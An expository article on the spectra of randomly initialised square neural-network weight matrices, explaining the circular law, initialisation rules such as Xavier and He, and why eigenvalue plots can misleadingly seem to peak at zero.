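# The spectrum of randomly initialised square weight matrices, and why many eigenvalues seem to sit near zero

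## What is the spectrum of a weight matrix, and how are the weights first drawn?

A neural network starts training with weight matrices full of random numbers. The spectrum of such a matrix is the set of its eigenvalues, which describe how the matrix stretches, shrinks and turns the signals that pass through it. By the circular law, a theorem about random matrices, the eigenvalues of a large square matrix with independent random entries spread evenly over a disk in the complex plane, without crowding at the centre. Some plots of these spectra still show a peak at zero, which makes most eigenvalues look tiny.

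Part of the conflict arises because people use "spectrum" for a matrix's eigenvalues, for its singular values, which are different numbers, and sometimes for the eigenvalues of a second matrix built from the first.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, one from each unit of the previous layer, and computes one weighted sum of them for each of its own units. The weights form a matrix W with a row for each output and a column for each input, so the sums are the vector Wx. The layer then applies an activation function to each sum separately. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W has eigenvalues only if it is square, which happens when both layers have the same number of units, called the width n.

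An eigenvalue of a square weight matrix W is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = λv. An n by n matrix has n eigenvalues, counting repeats, because they are the roots of det(W − zI), a polynomial of degree n in z. These roots can be complex even though the weights are real. The size of a complex number a + bi is its modulus, √(a² + b²), which is its distance from zero. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, a + bi and a − bi, so a plot of them is symmetric about the horizontal axis, as in the plots for random matrices of width 400 in *Learning the identity* (2026). The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and each conjugate pair multiplies to a² + b², which is positive, so the determinant is negative only when an odd number of real eigenvalues are negative.

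Singular values describe how W changes the lengths of vectors. W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values, which are never negative or complex. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses to study the weight matrices of trained networks. For a square random matrix, the density of these eigenvalues grows without limit towards zero, as follows from the formula in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024). A reader who mistakes a plot of this density for a plot of the eigenvalues of W itself will conclude that the eigenvalues of W crowd around zero.

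A 2 by 2 matrix shows how eigenvalues and singular values can differ. Let W have the rows (0, 1) and (1/4, 0), so that it sends (x, y) to (y, x/4). Applying W twice multiplies every vector by 1/4, so each eigenvalue squares to 1/4, and the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5. W maps the unit circle to an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.25, which are the singular values. The vector (0, 1) keeps its length of 1 even though both eigenvalues have modulus 0.5. Changing 1/4 to −1/4 turns the eigenvalues into the conjugate pair 0.5i and −0.5i but doesn't change the singular values. Changing it to 0 makes both eigenvalues 0, but (0, 1) still keeps its length.

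This matrix is the smallest of a family that Bordenave and Chafaï (2011) use in *Around the circular law* to show how much the two spectra can differ. The n by n version has ones just above the diagonal, a number κ in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues all have modulus κ^(1/n). With n = 100 and κ = 10⁻¹⁰, they lie on a circle of radius 0.79, but with κ = 0 they are all zero. The singular values barely change, because 99 of them equal 1 in both cases and the last equals κ. Matrices can behave this way when they are non-normal, meaning they have no full orthogonal set of eigenvectors, and random weight matrices are also non-normal.

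The eigenvalues and singular values are still related in two ways. First, no eigenvalue has a modulus greater than the largest singular value, which is also the spectral norm. This is because W maps a unit eigenvector v to λv, which has length |λ|, and W cannot map a unit vector to one longer than the spectral norm. Second, the product of all the moduli equals the product of all the singular values, since both equal the absolute value of the determinant. In the 2 by 2 example, 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 × 0.25. Bordenave and Chafaï derive both facts from Hermann Weyl's inequalities, by which the product of the k largest moduli is at most the product of the k largest singular values for every k, with equality at k = n. The same inequalities imply that no modulus is less than the smallest singular value, which can be much nearer to zero than any eigenvalue.

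### The Xavier rule

The starting weights have to differ from one another. If every weight in a layer has the same value, all its units compute the same output and receive the same correction in training, so they remain identical. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, checks this on a layer of 16 units and finds that with constant weights the corrections to any two units differ by 0.00. Random weights prevent this, but we still have to choose how large to make them. The best-known method is called Xavier or Glorot initialisation, after Xavier Glorot, and comes from Glorot and Bengio (2010), *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*.

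Their argument follows the variance of the numbers that travel through the network, first forwards and then backwards. Suppose a layer has p inputs and q outputs, and its weights are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance v, each output is a sum of p products, every one of which has variance σ²v. The output therefore has variance pσ²v, and the signal keeps its size if

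pσ² = 1.

Training also sends numbers the other way. To correct the weights, the training algorithm needs the derivative of the network's error with respect to each unit, and it computes these gradients from the last layer back to the first. The derivative at an input unit is a sum over the q units that it feeds, each term multiplied by the connecting weight and by the slope of the activation function. Glorot and Bengio take an activation function that is symmetric and has slope 1 at zero, like tanh, and assume that the starting signals are small enough to stay on its nearly straight middle part. The slope then drops out, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by qσ², and the gradient keeps its size if

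qσ² = 1.

When p and q differ, no variance satisfies both conditions. Glorot and Bengio settle on the compromise

σ² = 2/(p + q).

In a layer with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, this choice multiplies the variance by 1.51 on the forward pass and by 0.49 on the backward pass. The two factors always add up to 2. For a square matrix, p = q = n, so both conditions give σ² = 1/n and the compromise satisfies them exactly.

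The rule sets the variance of the weights but not the shape of their distribution. The normal version draws each weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/(p + q). The uniform version draws it evenly from the interval between −a and a. This distribution has variance a²/3, so matching the rule's variance requires a = √(6/(p + q)), or √(3/n) for a square matrix. At width 768, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.036 and the uniform interval is ±0.0625.

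Glorot and Bengio were replacing the common practice of drawing weights uniformly from ±1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. That range gives nσ² = 1/3, so each layer cuts the variance of the gradient passing back through it to a third, and four layers cut it to 1/81. They saw this decline in networks with a thousand units per layer, but were surprised to find that the gradients with respect to the *weights* had about the same variance in every layer. Their formula explains why. A weight's gradient is the product of the signal entering through that weight and the derivative at the unit it feeds. One layer closer to the input, the signal has three times the variance and the derivative has a third, so the changes cancel.

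### The gain of common initialisers

The gain g of a square weight matrix is the standard deviation of its weights times the square root of its width, g = σ√n. Its square, g² = nσ², is the factor from the variance argument. The gain also sets the scale of both the singular values and the eigenvalues. The squared singular values of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, so with n² entries of mean square σ², the average squared singular value is nσ² = g². For the eigenvalues, g is the radius of the disk in the circular law.

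| Initialiser for an n by n matrix | Standard deviation of a weight | Gain g |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier, normal or uniform | 1/√n | 1 |
| He | √(2/n) | 1.41 |
| Default of PyTorch's linear layer | 1/√(3n) | 0.577 |
| Fixed standard deviation, width 768 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Fixed standard deviation, width 4096 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| Width-scaled, as in some language models | √(2/(5n)) | 0.63 |
| Width-scaled, as in some language models | 0.5/√n | 0.50 |

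Glorot and Bengio measured something close to this scale, the average singular value of each layer's matrix of derivatives in tanh networks. They found around 0.8 with their rule and 0.5 with the older habit. By the quarter-circle law, the counterpart of the circular law for singular values, the average should be 0.85g, or 0.85 and 0.49 in the two cases.

The He initialiser is designed for ReLU, which breaks the assumption of a linear activation function. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) repeats the variance argument for ReLU. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it removes half the mean square of a sum that is symmetric about zero. Each layer then multiplies the mean square by nσ²/2, and keeping it constant requires σ² = 2/n, or g = √2. For a ten-layer ReLU network of width 256, *Dive into Deep Learning* reports that Xavier weights reduced the mean square of the activations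 to between 0.0006 and 0.0009 over four runs, close to the 0.001 predicted by ten halvings. With He weights, it ended between 0.57 and 1.2.

The derivation by He and colleagues incorrectly treats the activations within a layer as independent of each other. *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization* (Nguyen, 2021) does not need that assumption for Gaussian weights. A weight vector and its negative are equally likely, and ReLU passes the output of only one of them, so on average exactly half of the mean square remains at any width. The gradient's variance stays constant from layer to layer if and only if σ² = 2/n. For the activations' variance about their mean, Nguyen gives bounds that require the width to grow with the depth.

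PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build their networks, uses neither rule by default. According to PyTorch's *Linear* documentation, a new linear layer gets weights uniform on ±1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Glorot and Bengio set out to replace this practice in 2010. The range isn't obvious from the code, because in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear* the layer calls the He initialiser with a parameter of √5, the slope that a "leaky" ReLU would have for negative inputs. The gain for that slope is √(2/(1 + 5)) = 0.577, which gives the interval ±1/√n. The eigenvalues then fill a disk of radius 1/√3 rather than 1, as Dees, Agarwala and Lowman note in *Eigenvalues of Autoencoders in Training and at Initialization* (2022). Users can set the gain themselves, and PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) recommends √2 for ReLU and 5/3 for tanh, well above the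 1 that the straight-line argument gives.

Language models are often initialised with a standard deviation that doesn't depend on the width. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, with width 768 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives g = 0.55. In November 2026, 0.02 was still the default in Hugging Face's model library for the architectures in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), including Qwen 3.5. With the standard deviation fixed, g grows in proportion to √n, reaching 1 at width 2500 and 1.28 at width 4096. Two models with the same standard deviation but different widths can therefore start with quite different spectra.

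A fixed standard deviation can also be far too small. He and colleagues analysed an image network with ten convolutional layers, for which their rule gives standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059. Using 0.01 in every layer instead makes the gradient reaching the second layer about 17,000 times smaller, which they thought might explain why such networks had stalled.

Some recent language models tie the scale to the width again, but at a smaller value than Xavier's. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so g = 0.5 at any width, and notes that this matches the 0.006 used in DeepSeek-V3, which has width 7168. The baselines in *ArchSpace* (2026) use √(2/(5n)), or g = 0.63. Both cut off the bell curve at three standard deviations, which lowers the true gain by a little over one per cent. Individual matrices can start at a much smaller scale.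 The GPT-2 reproduction divides the weights that write into the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, by √(2L) for L blocks. With 12 blocks, the square matrix at the end of each attention step starts at g = 0.11.

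## Why do the eigenvalues fill a disk evenly?

Let W be an n by n matrix whose weights are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0 and variance g²/n, where g is the gain. The circular law states that, as n grows with g and the shape of the distribution fixed, the fraction of eigenvalues in a region of the complex plane tends with probability one to the fraction of the disk |z| ≤ g that the region covers. For a Xavier matrix, where g = 1, a patch that covers a tenth of the disk holds about a tenth of the eigenvalues, whether it lies at the centre or at the rim. Multiplying a matrix by g multiplies every eigenvalue by g, so we take g = 1 below unless stated otherwise.

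The circular law gives the limiting fraction of eigenvalues in each region, so a few could lie outside the disk without contradicting it. Alt, Erdős and Krüger (2019) point out in *Spectral radius of random matrices with independent entries* that locating the outermost eigenvalue therefore needs a separate proof.

### From conjecture to theorem

The circular law was conjectured in the early 1950s, according to *Random Matrices* (2007) by Terence Tao and Van Vu. It was modelled on Eugene Wigner's semicircle law for symmetric random matrices, whose eigenvalues are all real. In 1965 Jean Ginibre found an exact formula for the joint density of the eigenvalues when the entries are complex Gaussian numbers. Madan Lal Mehta used this formula in 1967 to prove the circular law for that case, and Alan Edelman later proved it for the harder case of real Gaussian entries.

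For most other distributions there is no such formula. Vyacheslav Girko found a way around this in 1984, but he never showed that a certain average of logarithms converges, so *Matrix Random Walks and the Lima Bean Law* (2025) still calls his result a conjecture. Zhidong Bai filled the gap in 1997, but his proof needed entries with a bounded probability density, which rules out weights that are +1 or −1 at random. By 2008 the remaining condition was that a moment slightly higher than the variance be finite. *Random matrices* (Tao, Vu and Krishnapur, 2008; published in 2010) removed that condition too, requiring only independent entries from one distribution with a finite variance.

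### The complex Gaussian case

Ginibre's formula applies when each entry has independent Gaussian real and imaginary parts of variance 1/(2n). Neural networks rarely use complex weights, but it is easiest to see where the disk comes from in this case.

The probability density of such a matrix is proportional to exp(−n Σ|Wᵢⱼ|²). Byun and Forrester (2023), in *Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles II*, outline a derivation due to Freeman Dyson. Every square matrix equals UTU*, where U is unitary (the complex version of a rotation) and T is upper triangular, with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Unitary matrices preserve the sum of squared entries, so the exponent splits into one part for the eigenvalues and another for the entries of T above the diagonal. Changing variables from the entries of W to U and T brings in a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ|² for every pair of eigenvalues. Integrating over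 everything except the eigenvalues leaves

p(λ₁, …, λₙ) ∝ exp(−n Σ|λᵢ|²) × ∏ |λᵢ − λⱼ|², with the product over all pairs i < j.

The exponential pulls every eigenvalue towards the origin. The product is zero when two eigenvalues coincide and grows as they separate, so it acts as a repulsion. Without this repulsion, the eigenvalues would be independent and would actually crowd around zero, each typically within about 1/√n of it, or 0.03 at n = 1000.

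The same formula describes a cloud of electric charges in a plane, and balancing the forces gives the shape of the cloud. After taking the logarithm of p, the pull on an eigenvalue at distance r from the origin is 2nr, and another eigenvalue at distance d pushes it away with force 2/d. In a cloud with circular symmetry, the charges farther out than r cancel, while those closer in push as if they all sat at the origin. (This is Gauss's law in two dimensions.) If N(r) eigenvalues lie within distance r, the total push is therefore 2N(r)/r. It equals the pull when

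N(r) = nr².

The number of eigenvalues within distance r of zero is therefore proportional to the area of the circle of radius r, so the density is even. This number reaches n at r = 1, where the disk ends. The probability of a large departure from this arrangement falls exponentially in n², by a theorem of Hiai and Petz that Bordenave and Chafaï cite.

The force argument treats the eigenvalues as a continuous cloud, but in the complex Gaussian case the mean density is also known exactly at every n. Integrating p over all eigenvalues except one gives

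ρₙ(z) = (1/π) e^(−n|z|²) Σ (n|z|²)ᵏ/k!, with k running from 0 to n − 1,

the form in which it appears in *Extremes of 2d Coulomb gas* (2017). The terms of the sum, multiplied by the exponential, are the probabilities of a Poisson variable, the usual model for a count of rare independent events. So the density at z is 1/π times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean n|z|² is below n.

A Poisson variable with mean m has standard deviation √m, so it rarely strays far from m in relative terms. Inside the disk the mean n|z|² is less than n, and for large n the variable is almost certainly below n. Outside the disk it almost certainly isn't. For n = 1000 the numbers are:

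| Distance from the origin | Mean of the Poisson variable | Density as a share of 1/π |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 | 902.5 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1000 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 1102.5 | 0.0008 |
| 1.1 | 1210 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The share is exactly 1 at the origin for any width, because a Poisson variable with mean 0 is always 0. The average spectrum of these matrices has no peak at zero, even when the matrix is small.

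*Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles I* (2022), the companion to Byun and Forrester's review, credits Ginibre with noticing the sharp drop at the rim. The drop takes place over a distance of order 1/√n. At a distance 1 + u/√(2n) from the origin, the density is close to erfc(u)/2 of its inside value, where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 2 to 0 as u increases. Farther out, the density is exponentially small. From an expansion in *On stability of outliers from the circular law* (2026), with t = |z|² greater than 1, its share of 1/π is approximately

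exp(−n(t − 1 − ln t)) / ((t − 1)√(2πn)),

which gives the last row of the table.

The result so far is about the average over many random matrices, but a network starts from a single draw. Jack Silverstein extended the result to single draws with an argument like one for the law of large numbers. Let f be a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region, and average its values at the n eigenvalues. The fourth power of the difference between this average and its expected value has a mean of order 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so the difference tends to zero with probability one as n grows.

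### Why only the variance matters

Real weights, uniform weights and random signs need a different proof. The general proof combines potential theory, Girko's method for converting the eigenvalue problem into one about singular values, and estimates of those singular values. *From random matrices to systems of particles in interaction* (2025) highlights these three tools.

Potential theory comes in through the average logarithm of the distance from a point z to the eigenvalues,

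L(z) = (1/n) Σ log|λᵢ − z| = (1/n) log|det(W − zI)|.

Up to a sign, L(z) is the electric potential at z if every eigenvalue carries a charge of 1/n. Applying the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions of the plane) to L and dividing by 2π gives the density of eigenvalues, so it is enough to find the limit of L(z) for almost every z. If the eigenvalues are spread evenly over a disk of radius 1, L(z) is (|z|² − 1)/2 inside the disk and log|z| outside. The Laplacian of the inside formula is 2, which gives a density of 2/(2π) = 1/π. The Laplacian of log|z| is zero away from the origin, so the density outside the disk is zero.

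A short calculation shows why the shape of the weights' distribution drops out. Expanding det(W − zI) gives a sum of products of different weights, each multiplied by a power of z. Square its modulus and take the mean. The weights are independent with mean 0, so a product averages to zero unless every weight in it appears twice. Each surviving product of k squared weights contributes 1/nᵏ, and counting them gives

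mean of |det(W − zI)|² = (n!/nⁿ) Σ (n|z|²)ᵏ/k!, with k running from 0 to n.

The calculation uses only independence, zero mean and variance 1/n. The sum is almost the same as the one in the Gaussian density. Taking the logarithm, dividing by 2n and letting n grow gives (|z|² − 1)/2 inside the unit disk and log|z| outside, which is the potential of a uniform distribution on that disk.

Because the mean of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the mean, this calculation shows only that the expected value of L(z) cannot exceed the disk's potential in the limit. It isn't yet a proof, because a few matrices with very large determinants could make the mean square large even if the typical determinant is far smaller.

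To rule this out, Girko replaced the eigenvalues with singular values. The modulus of a determinant is also the product of the singular values, so L(z) is the average logarithm of the singular values of W − zI. These singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of a Hermitian matrix, the complex counterpart of a symmetric one. Mathematicians have good methods for finding the limiting distribution of such eigenvalues from the matrix's entries. For each z, that limit is the same for every distribution of the weights with mean 0 and variance 1/n.

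The difficulty comes from the logarithm, because log s tends to minus infinity as s approaches 0. A single singular value of size e⁻ⁿ lowers the average logarithm by 1 but has no visible effect on a histogram of n values. For example, setting κ to 0 in the previous section's matrix barely changes the singular values but sends every eigenvalue to the origin. A random matrix obeys the circular law only because its smallest singular values are not small enough to have this effect.

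Tao and Vu proved this with two bounds, which Bordenave and Chafaï reproduce. The smallest singular value of W − zI is almost certainly at least n⁻ᵇ, for some constant b. The i-th smallest is at least a constant times i/n for i greater than n^(1−γ), where γ is some small positive number. The second bound does not cover about n^(1−γ) of the singular values, but each of these contributes at most b log n to the sum of logarithms. After division by n, their share is at most of order n^(−γ) log n, which tends to zero. The share of the others stays bounded as n grows, because the average of |log(i/n)| does.

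The bound on the i-th smallest singular value comes from geometry, since a matrix has small singular values when some of its rows nearly lie in the space spanned by the others. The distance from a random row of W to a fixed subspace of dimension d is close to √(1 − d/n), whatever the distribution of the weights, so a row is rarely close to a subspace whose dimension is well below n. The smallest singular value is harder to bound, especially when the weights are random signs, because such a matrix has a positive probability of being singular. This difficulty is why Bai's density condition took so long to remove. Counting small singular values is still a central step in newer work, including *The circular law for non-Hermitian random band matrices…* (Han, 2025).

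The same argument covers uniform Xavier weights. After multiplication by √n, they are uniform between −√3 and √3 at every width, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their singular values, with or without the shift by z, have the same limits as those of Gaussian weights. L(z) therefore has the same limit, and so do the eigenvalues. The argument also covers normal distributions cut off at three standard deviations, where the disk's radius equals the slightly reduced gain. With a fixed standard deviation such as 0.02, the disk grows with the width, but the theorem applies after dividing W by its gain.

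The theorem describes a limit, but it is a good approximation at the widths of real networks. Tao and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of two matrices of width 5000, one of random signs and one of Gaussian entries, and the disks look alike. Bordenave and Chafaï show the same at width 1000. For weights with finite moments of every order and a bounded density, such as Gaussian or uniform weights, Alt and colleagues prove that the error in the average of a smooth function over the eigenvalues is of order 1/n, up to an arbitrarily small power of n. Their theorem also covers small patches of the disk, down to a radius slightly greater than 1/√n, the typical distance between neighbouring eigenvalues (0.016 at width 4096).

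### Real matrices have some real eigenvalues

A plot of the spectrum of a real weight matrix differs from an even disk in one way, because some of the eigenvalues lie exactly on the horizontal axis.

For real Gaussian weights, Byun and Forrester give the expected number of real eigenvalues as

1/2 + √(2n/π) × (1 − 3/(8n) − …).

At n = 1000, the expected number of real eigenvalues is 25.7, of which the leading term √(2n/π) contributes 25.2. The standard deviation is about 3.9, so most matrices of that width have between 18 and 34 real eigenvalues. The count is always even when n is even, because the complex eigenvalues come in pairs. At width 4096 the expected number is 51.6, or 1.3 per cent of the total. The share is about 30 per cent at n = 10, but it shrinks like 1/√n and so vanishes in the large-n limit that the circular law describes.

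The real eigenvalues also spread evenly, over the interval from −1 to 1, so they produce no peak at zero either. Bordenave and Chafaï collected the real eigenvalues of 500 matrices of width 300 with Gaussian entries and 500 more with random signs. The formula gives about 14 per matrix, or roughly 7,000 for each kind. Byun and Forrester note that the leading term holds for a wider class of real random matrices than Gaussian ones.

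The electric picture explains the streak along the real axis. The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in mirror-image pairs a ± bi, and the two members of a pair repel each other like any other two eigenvalues. The joint density therefore contains a factor 2b, which vanishes as the pair approaches the axis. Complex eigenvalues are sparser within a distance of order 1/√n of the axis than in the rest of the disk, and the real eigenvalues make up the difference. When the spectra of many matrices are overlaid, this looks like a dense horizontal line with a pale border.

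Real eigenvalues are also why the real case took so long to solve exactly. The joint density of the eigenvalues has a different form for each possible number of real ones, and Ginibre obtained it only for matrices whose eigenvalues are all real. Lehmann and Sommers found the general formula about 25 years later, and Edelman derived it independently a few years after that. The probability that all n eigenvalues are real is 2^(−n(n−1)/4), which falls from 0.71 for n = 2 to 0.0055 for n = 6.

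### What breaks the disk

The theorem requires the weights to be independent, with mean zero and the same finite variance. The effect of dropping a condition depends very much on which one it is.

**A nonzero mean** adds an outlier and leaves the disk unchanged. If every weight has mean m, W is the sum of a mean-zero matrix and a matrix whose entries all equal m. The second matrix has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is nm. Tao and colleagues prove that adding a matrix of such low rank does not change the limiting distribution. Tao (2010), in *Outliers in the spectrum of iid matrices with bounded rank perturbations*, shows that the extra eigenvalue lies close to nm when nm is a fixed number outside the disk. The weights are of order 1/√n, and a mean of that order makes nm of order √n. For example, at width 1000, weights drawn uniformly from −1/√n to 1/√n give a disk of radius 0.58.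 Drawing them from 0 to 2/√n gives the same disk plus an eigenvalue near √n = 31.6.

More than one outlier can appear if the mean varies between columns. Rajan and Abbott (2006), in *Eigenvalue Spectra of Random Matrices for Neural Networks*, modelled networks of biological neurons, in which each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets. They gave some columns a positive mean and the others a negative one, balanced so that the overall mean was zero. The matrix of means then has only zero eigenvalues. But at width 1000, several eigenvalues of the full matrix fell outside the disk, in different places for each draw. Subtracting a constant from each row to make it sum to zero brought these eigenvalues back inside. Tao's theorem for large perturbations predicts such random outliers.

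Correlated entries can change the shape. If each weight Wᵢⱼ has correlation τ with its mirror image Wⱼᵢ, the disk becomes an ellipse with half-axis 1 + τ along the real axis and 1 − τ along the imaginary axis. At τ = 1 the matrix is symmetric and the ellipse flattens into the interval from −2 to 2, where the eigenvalues follow Wigner's semicircle law and are densest at zero. Symmetrising a weight matrix before computing its spectrum therefore creates a concentration around zero that the original matrix didn't have. Orthogonal matrices, which can also be used to initialise a network, have dependent entries too. They preserve lengths, so all their eigenvalues lie on the unit circle instead of filling the disk. Dependence between entries doesn't always change the shape, however. Bordenave and Chafaï cite a proof that a square block cut from a random unitary matrix follows the circular law, after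 rescaling, if the block is a vanishing part of the whole.

If the weights have **unequal variances**, the eigenvalues usually still fill a disk, but unevenly. Alt and colleagues show that they fill a disk when the weights are independent with mean zero and all the variances are of order 1/n. The disk's radius is the square root of the spectral radius of the matrix of variances. Rajan and Abbott calculated the density for a matrix with two kinds of column. In one of their examples, half the columns have variance 1/n and half have variance 16.7/n. The squared radius is n times the average variance, so the radius is 2.97. By their formula, 34 per cent of the eigenvalues lie within distance 1 of the origin, compared with 11 per cent for an even disk. The eigenvalues of a single square matrix with independent weights can therefore gather towards the centre, but the standard initialisers don't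 produce this effect, because they give every weight in a matrix the same variance.

The eigenvalues can still fill the disk evenly when the entries have unequal variances, if those variances balance across rows and columns. Han studies band matrices, whose nonzero entries lie close to the diagonal, and proves the circular law for Gaussian entries when every row and column has the same total variance and the bandwidth exceeds n^(2/3) by a factor of a small power of n. For a type of band matrix built from blocks, *Circular law for non-Hermitian block band matrices with slowly growing bandwidth* (2025) proves that the circular law holds whenever the bandwidth grows without limit as n grows. If the bandwidth stays fixed, the limit is generally not the even disk.

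If the weights have infinite variance, the eigenvalues no longer fill a disk. Suppose the probability that a weight exceeds t in size falls only as t^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. The mean square of the determinant is then infinite, so the calculation above no longer works. Bordenave and Chafaï describe the limiting density when the matrix is divided by n^(1/α) instead of √n. It depends only on α and still has circular symmetry, but it has no edge. Far from the origin it falls off roughly like exp(−(α/2)r^α), and as α approaches 2 it becomes the even disk again. The singular values have much heavier tails than the eigenvalues, with a density that falls only as a power of the distance. Gaussian, uniform and truncated Gaussian weights all have finite variance, so this case does not normally apply to a freshly initialised network.

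## How large can the largest eigenvalue be?

The spectral radius of W is the largest modulus among its eigenvalues. For a large Xavier matrix it is close to 1, the radius of the disk. The circular law implies that the spectral radius can't stay a fixed distance below 1 as n grows, because a thin ring just inside the edge of the disk holds a fixed share of the eigenvalues. The law doesn't rule out a few eigenvalues farther out, such as the outlier of a matrix whose weights have a nonzero mean. Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada (2020), in *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix*, therefore take only the lower bound from the circular law and prove the upper bound separately.

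We again take g = 1.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is the simplest upper bound on the spectral radius that holds for every square matrix, random or not. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries, so the Frobenius norm is at least the largest singular value, which is at least the spectral radius. A Xavier matrix has n² entries with mean square 1/n, so its Frobenius norm is about √n, or 31.6 at n = 1000.

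Gershgorin's theorem places every eigenvalue λ of W in a disk centred on some diagonal entry Wᵢᵢ, with radius Σ|Wᵢⱼ| over j ≠ i. If an eigenvector v is scaled so that its entry of largest modulus, vᵢ, equals 1, row i of Wv = λv gives λ = Wᵢᵢ + ΣWᵢⱼvⱼ over the same j, and no vⱼ has a modulus greater than 1. The theorem is useful when the diagonal dominates. Dive into Deep Learning's *Eigendecompositions* applies it to a 4 by 4 matrix with 1, 3, 5 and 9 on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere, and places the largest eigenvalue, 9.08, between 8.1 and 9.9. In a Gaussian Xavier matrix of width 1000, the diagonal entries are around 0.03 in size, but the absolute values of the other entries in a row add up to about 25. The largest of the thousand disks has a radius of about 27.

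Gershgorin's bound depends only on the absolute values of the weights, and no bound that uses only those values can be much tighter. If we make every weight in W positive, the absolute values don't change, but each row now sums to about 25, so the matrix has an eigenvalue near 25. The spectral radius of W itself is close to 1 only because the signs are random and the weights in each row mostly cancel.

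| Quantity | Value at n = 1000, g = 1 | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 31.6 | √n |
| Gershgorin disks, Gaussian weights | 25 for a typical row | 0.80√n |
| Spectral norm | 1.99 | tends to 2 |
| Spectral radius | 1.02 | tends to 1 |

### The spectral norm

The spectral norm does depend on the signs. For Gaussian weights, its mean is at most 2 at every width, a bound that Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, credit to Yehoram Gordon. The spectral norm is the maximum of yᵀWx over all unit vectors x and y. Gordon's method compares yᵀWx with the simpler expression (aᵀx + bᵀy)/√n, where a and b are vectors of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The simpler expression varies at least as much from one pair (x, y) to another, so a comparison theorem for Gaussian variables implies that its maximum is at least as large on average. That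 maximum is the length of a plus the length of b, divided by √n. Each length is at most √n on average, which gives the bound of 2.

A single draw stays close to this mean. If we change the weights by amounts whose squares add up to δ², the spectral norm changes by at most δ, and functions of Gaussian variables with this property rarely stray far from their mean. Since each weight has variance 1/n, the result is

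P(spectral norm > 2 + t) ≤ exp(−nt²/2).

At n = 1000, the spectral norm exceeds 2.1 with probability at most 0.7 per cent, and 2.2 with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. No eigenvalue has a modulus greater than the spectral norm, so the same bounds hold for the spectral radius.

The bound on the norm is nearly tight. For n = 1000, the Tracy–Widom law for the largest singular value gives a mean of about 1.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. The norm also tends to 2 for uniform weights, by a theorem of Bai and Yin that requires only a finite fourth moment.

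The spectral norm bounds the spectral radius, but it is too large by a factor of two at any width. W also changes the direction of the vector it stretches by 2, so applying W again stretches the result by much less. Alt and colleagues interpret the gap between the norm of 2 and the radius of 1 as a sign that W is far from normal.

### The argument through powers

We can remove the factor of two by looking at powers of W. If Wv = λv, then Wᵏv = λᵏv, so |λ|ᵏ is at most the spectral norm of Wᵏ, which is at most its Frobenius norm. Taking the k-th root gives

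spectral radius ≤ ‖Wᵏ‖^(1/k)

for every k and for either norm. The root makes this powerful, since it flattens any factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in k.

The entry of Wᵏ in row i and column j is a sum over k-step paths from i to j. There are nᵏ⁻¹ such paths, and each contributes a product of k weights, with mean square 1/nᵏ if no weight repeats. When k is small compared with √n, hardly any paths repeat a weight, and the products for different paths are uncorrelated. The mean square of the entry is therefore about nᵏ⁻¹/nᵏ = 1/n, the same as for an entry of W. Since Wᵏ has n² entries, the mean squared Frobenius norm is about n for each of these powers.

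The 2k-th root of n is exp(ln n/(2k)), which tends to 1 when k grows faster than ln n. But k must not grow too fast either, because the paths that repeat weights eventually dominate. For complex Gaussian entries we can count all the paths exactly, and the mean squared Frobenius norm of Wᵏ is

n² [∏(1 + j/n) − ∏(1 − j/n)] / ((k + 1)(k + 2)), with j running from 0 to k + 1.

At n = 1000 this gives the following values. The last column bounds the average spectral radius.

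| Power k | Mean squared Frobenius norm of Wᵏ | Its 2k-th root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 1000 | 5.62 |
| 5 | 1000 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1000 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 1007 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 1291 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 14,192 | 1.05 |

With k = 5 the bound already matches the spectral norm. At k = 100 the mean has grown fourteenfold, but taking the 200th root reduces this to a factor of about 1.01.

The same numbers give an upper bound on the chance of an outlier. If the spectral radius exceeds r, the squared Frobenius norm of Wᵏ exceeds r²ᵏ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the squared norm is this large is at most its mean divided by r²ᵏ. For r = 1.1 and k = 100, the bound is 14,192/1.1²⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10,000.

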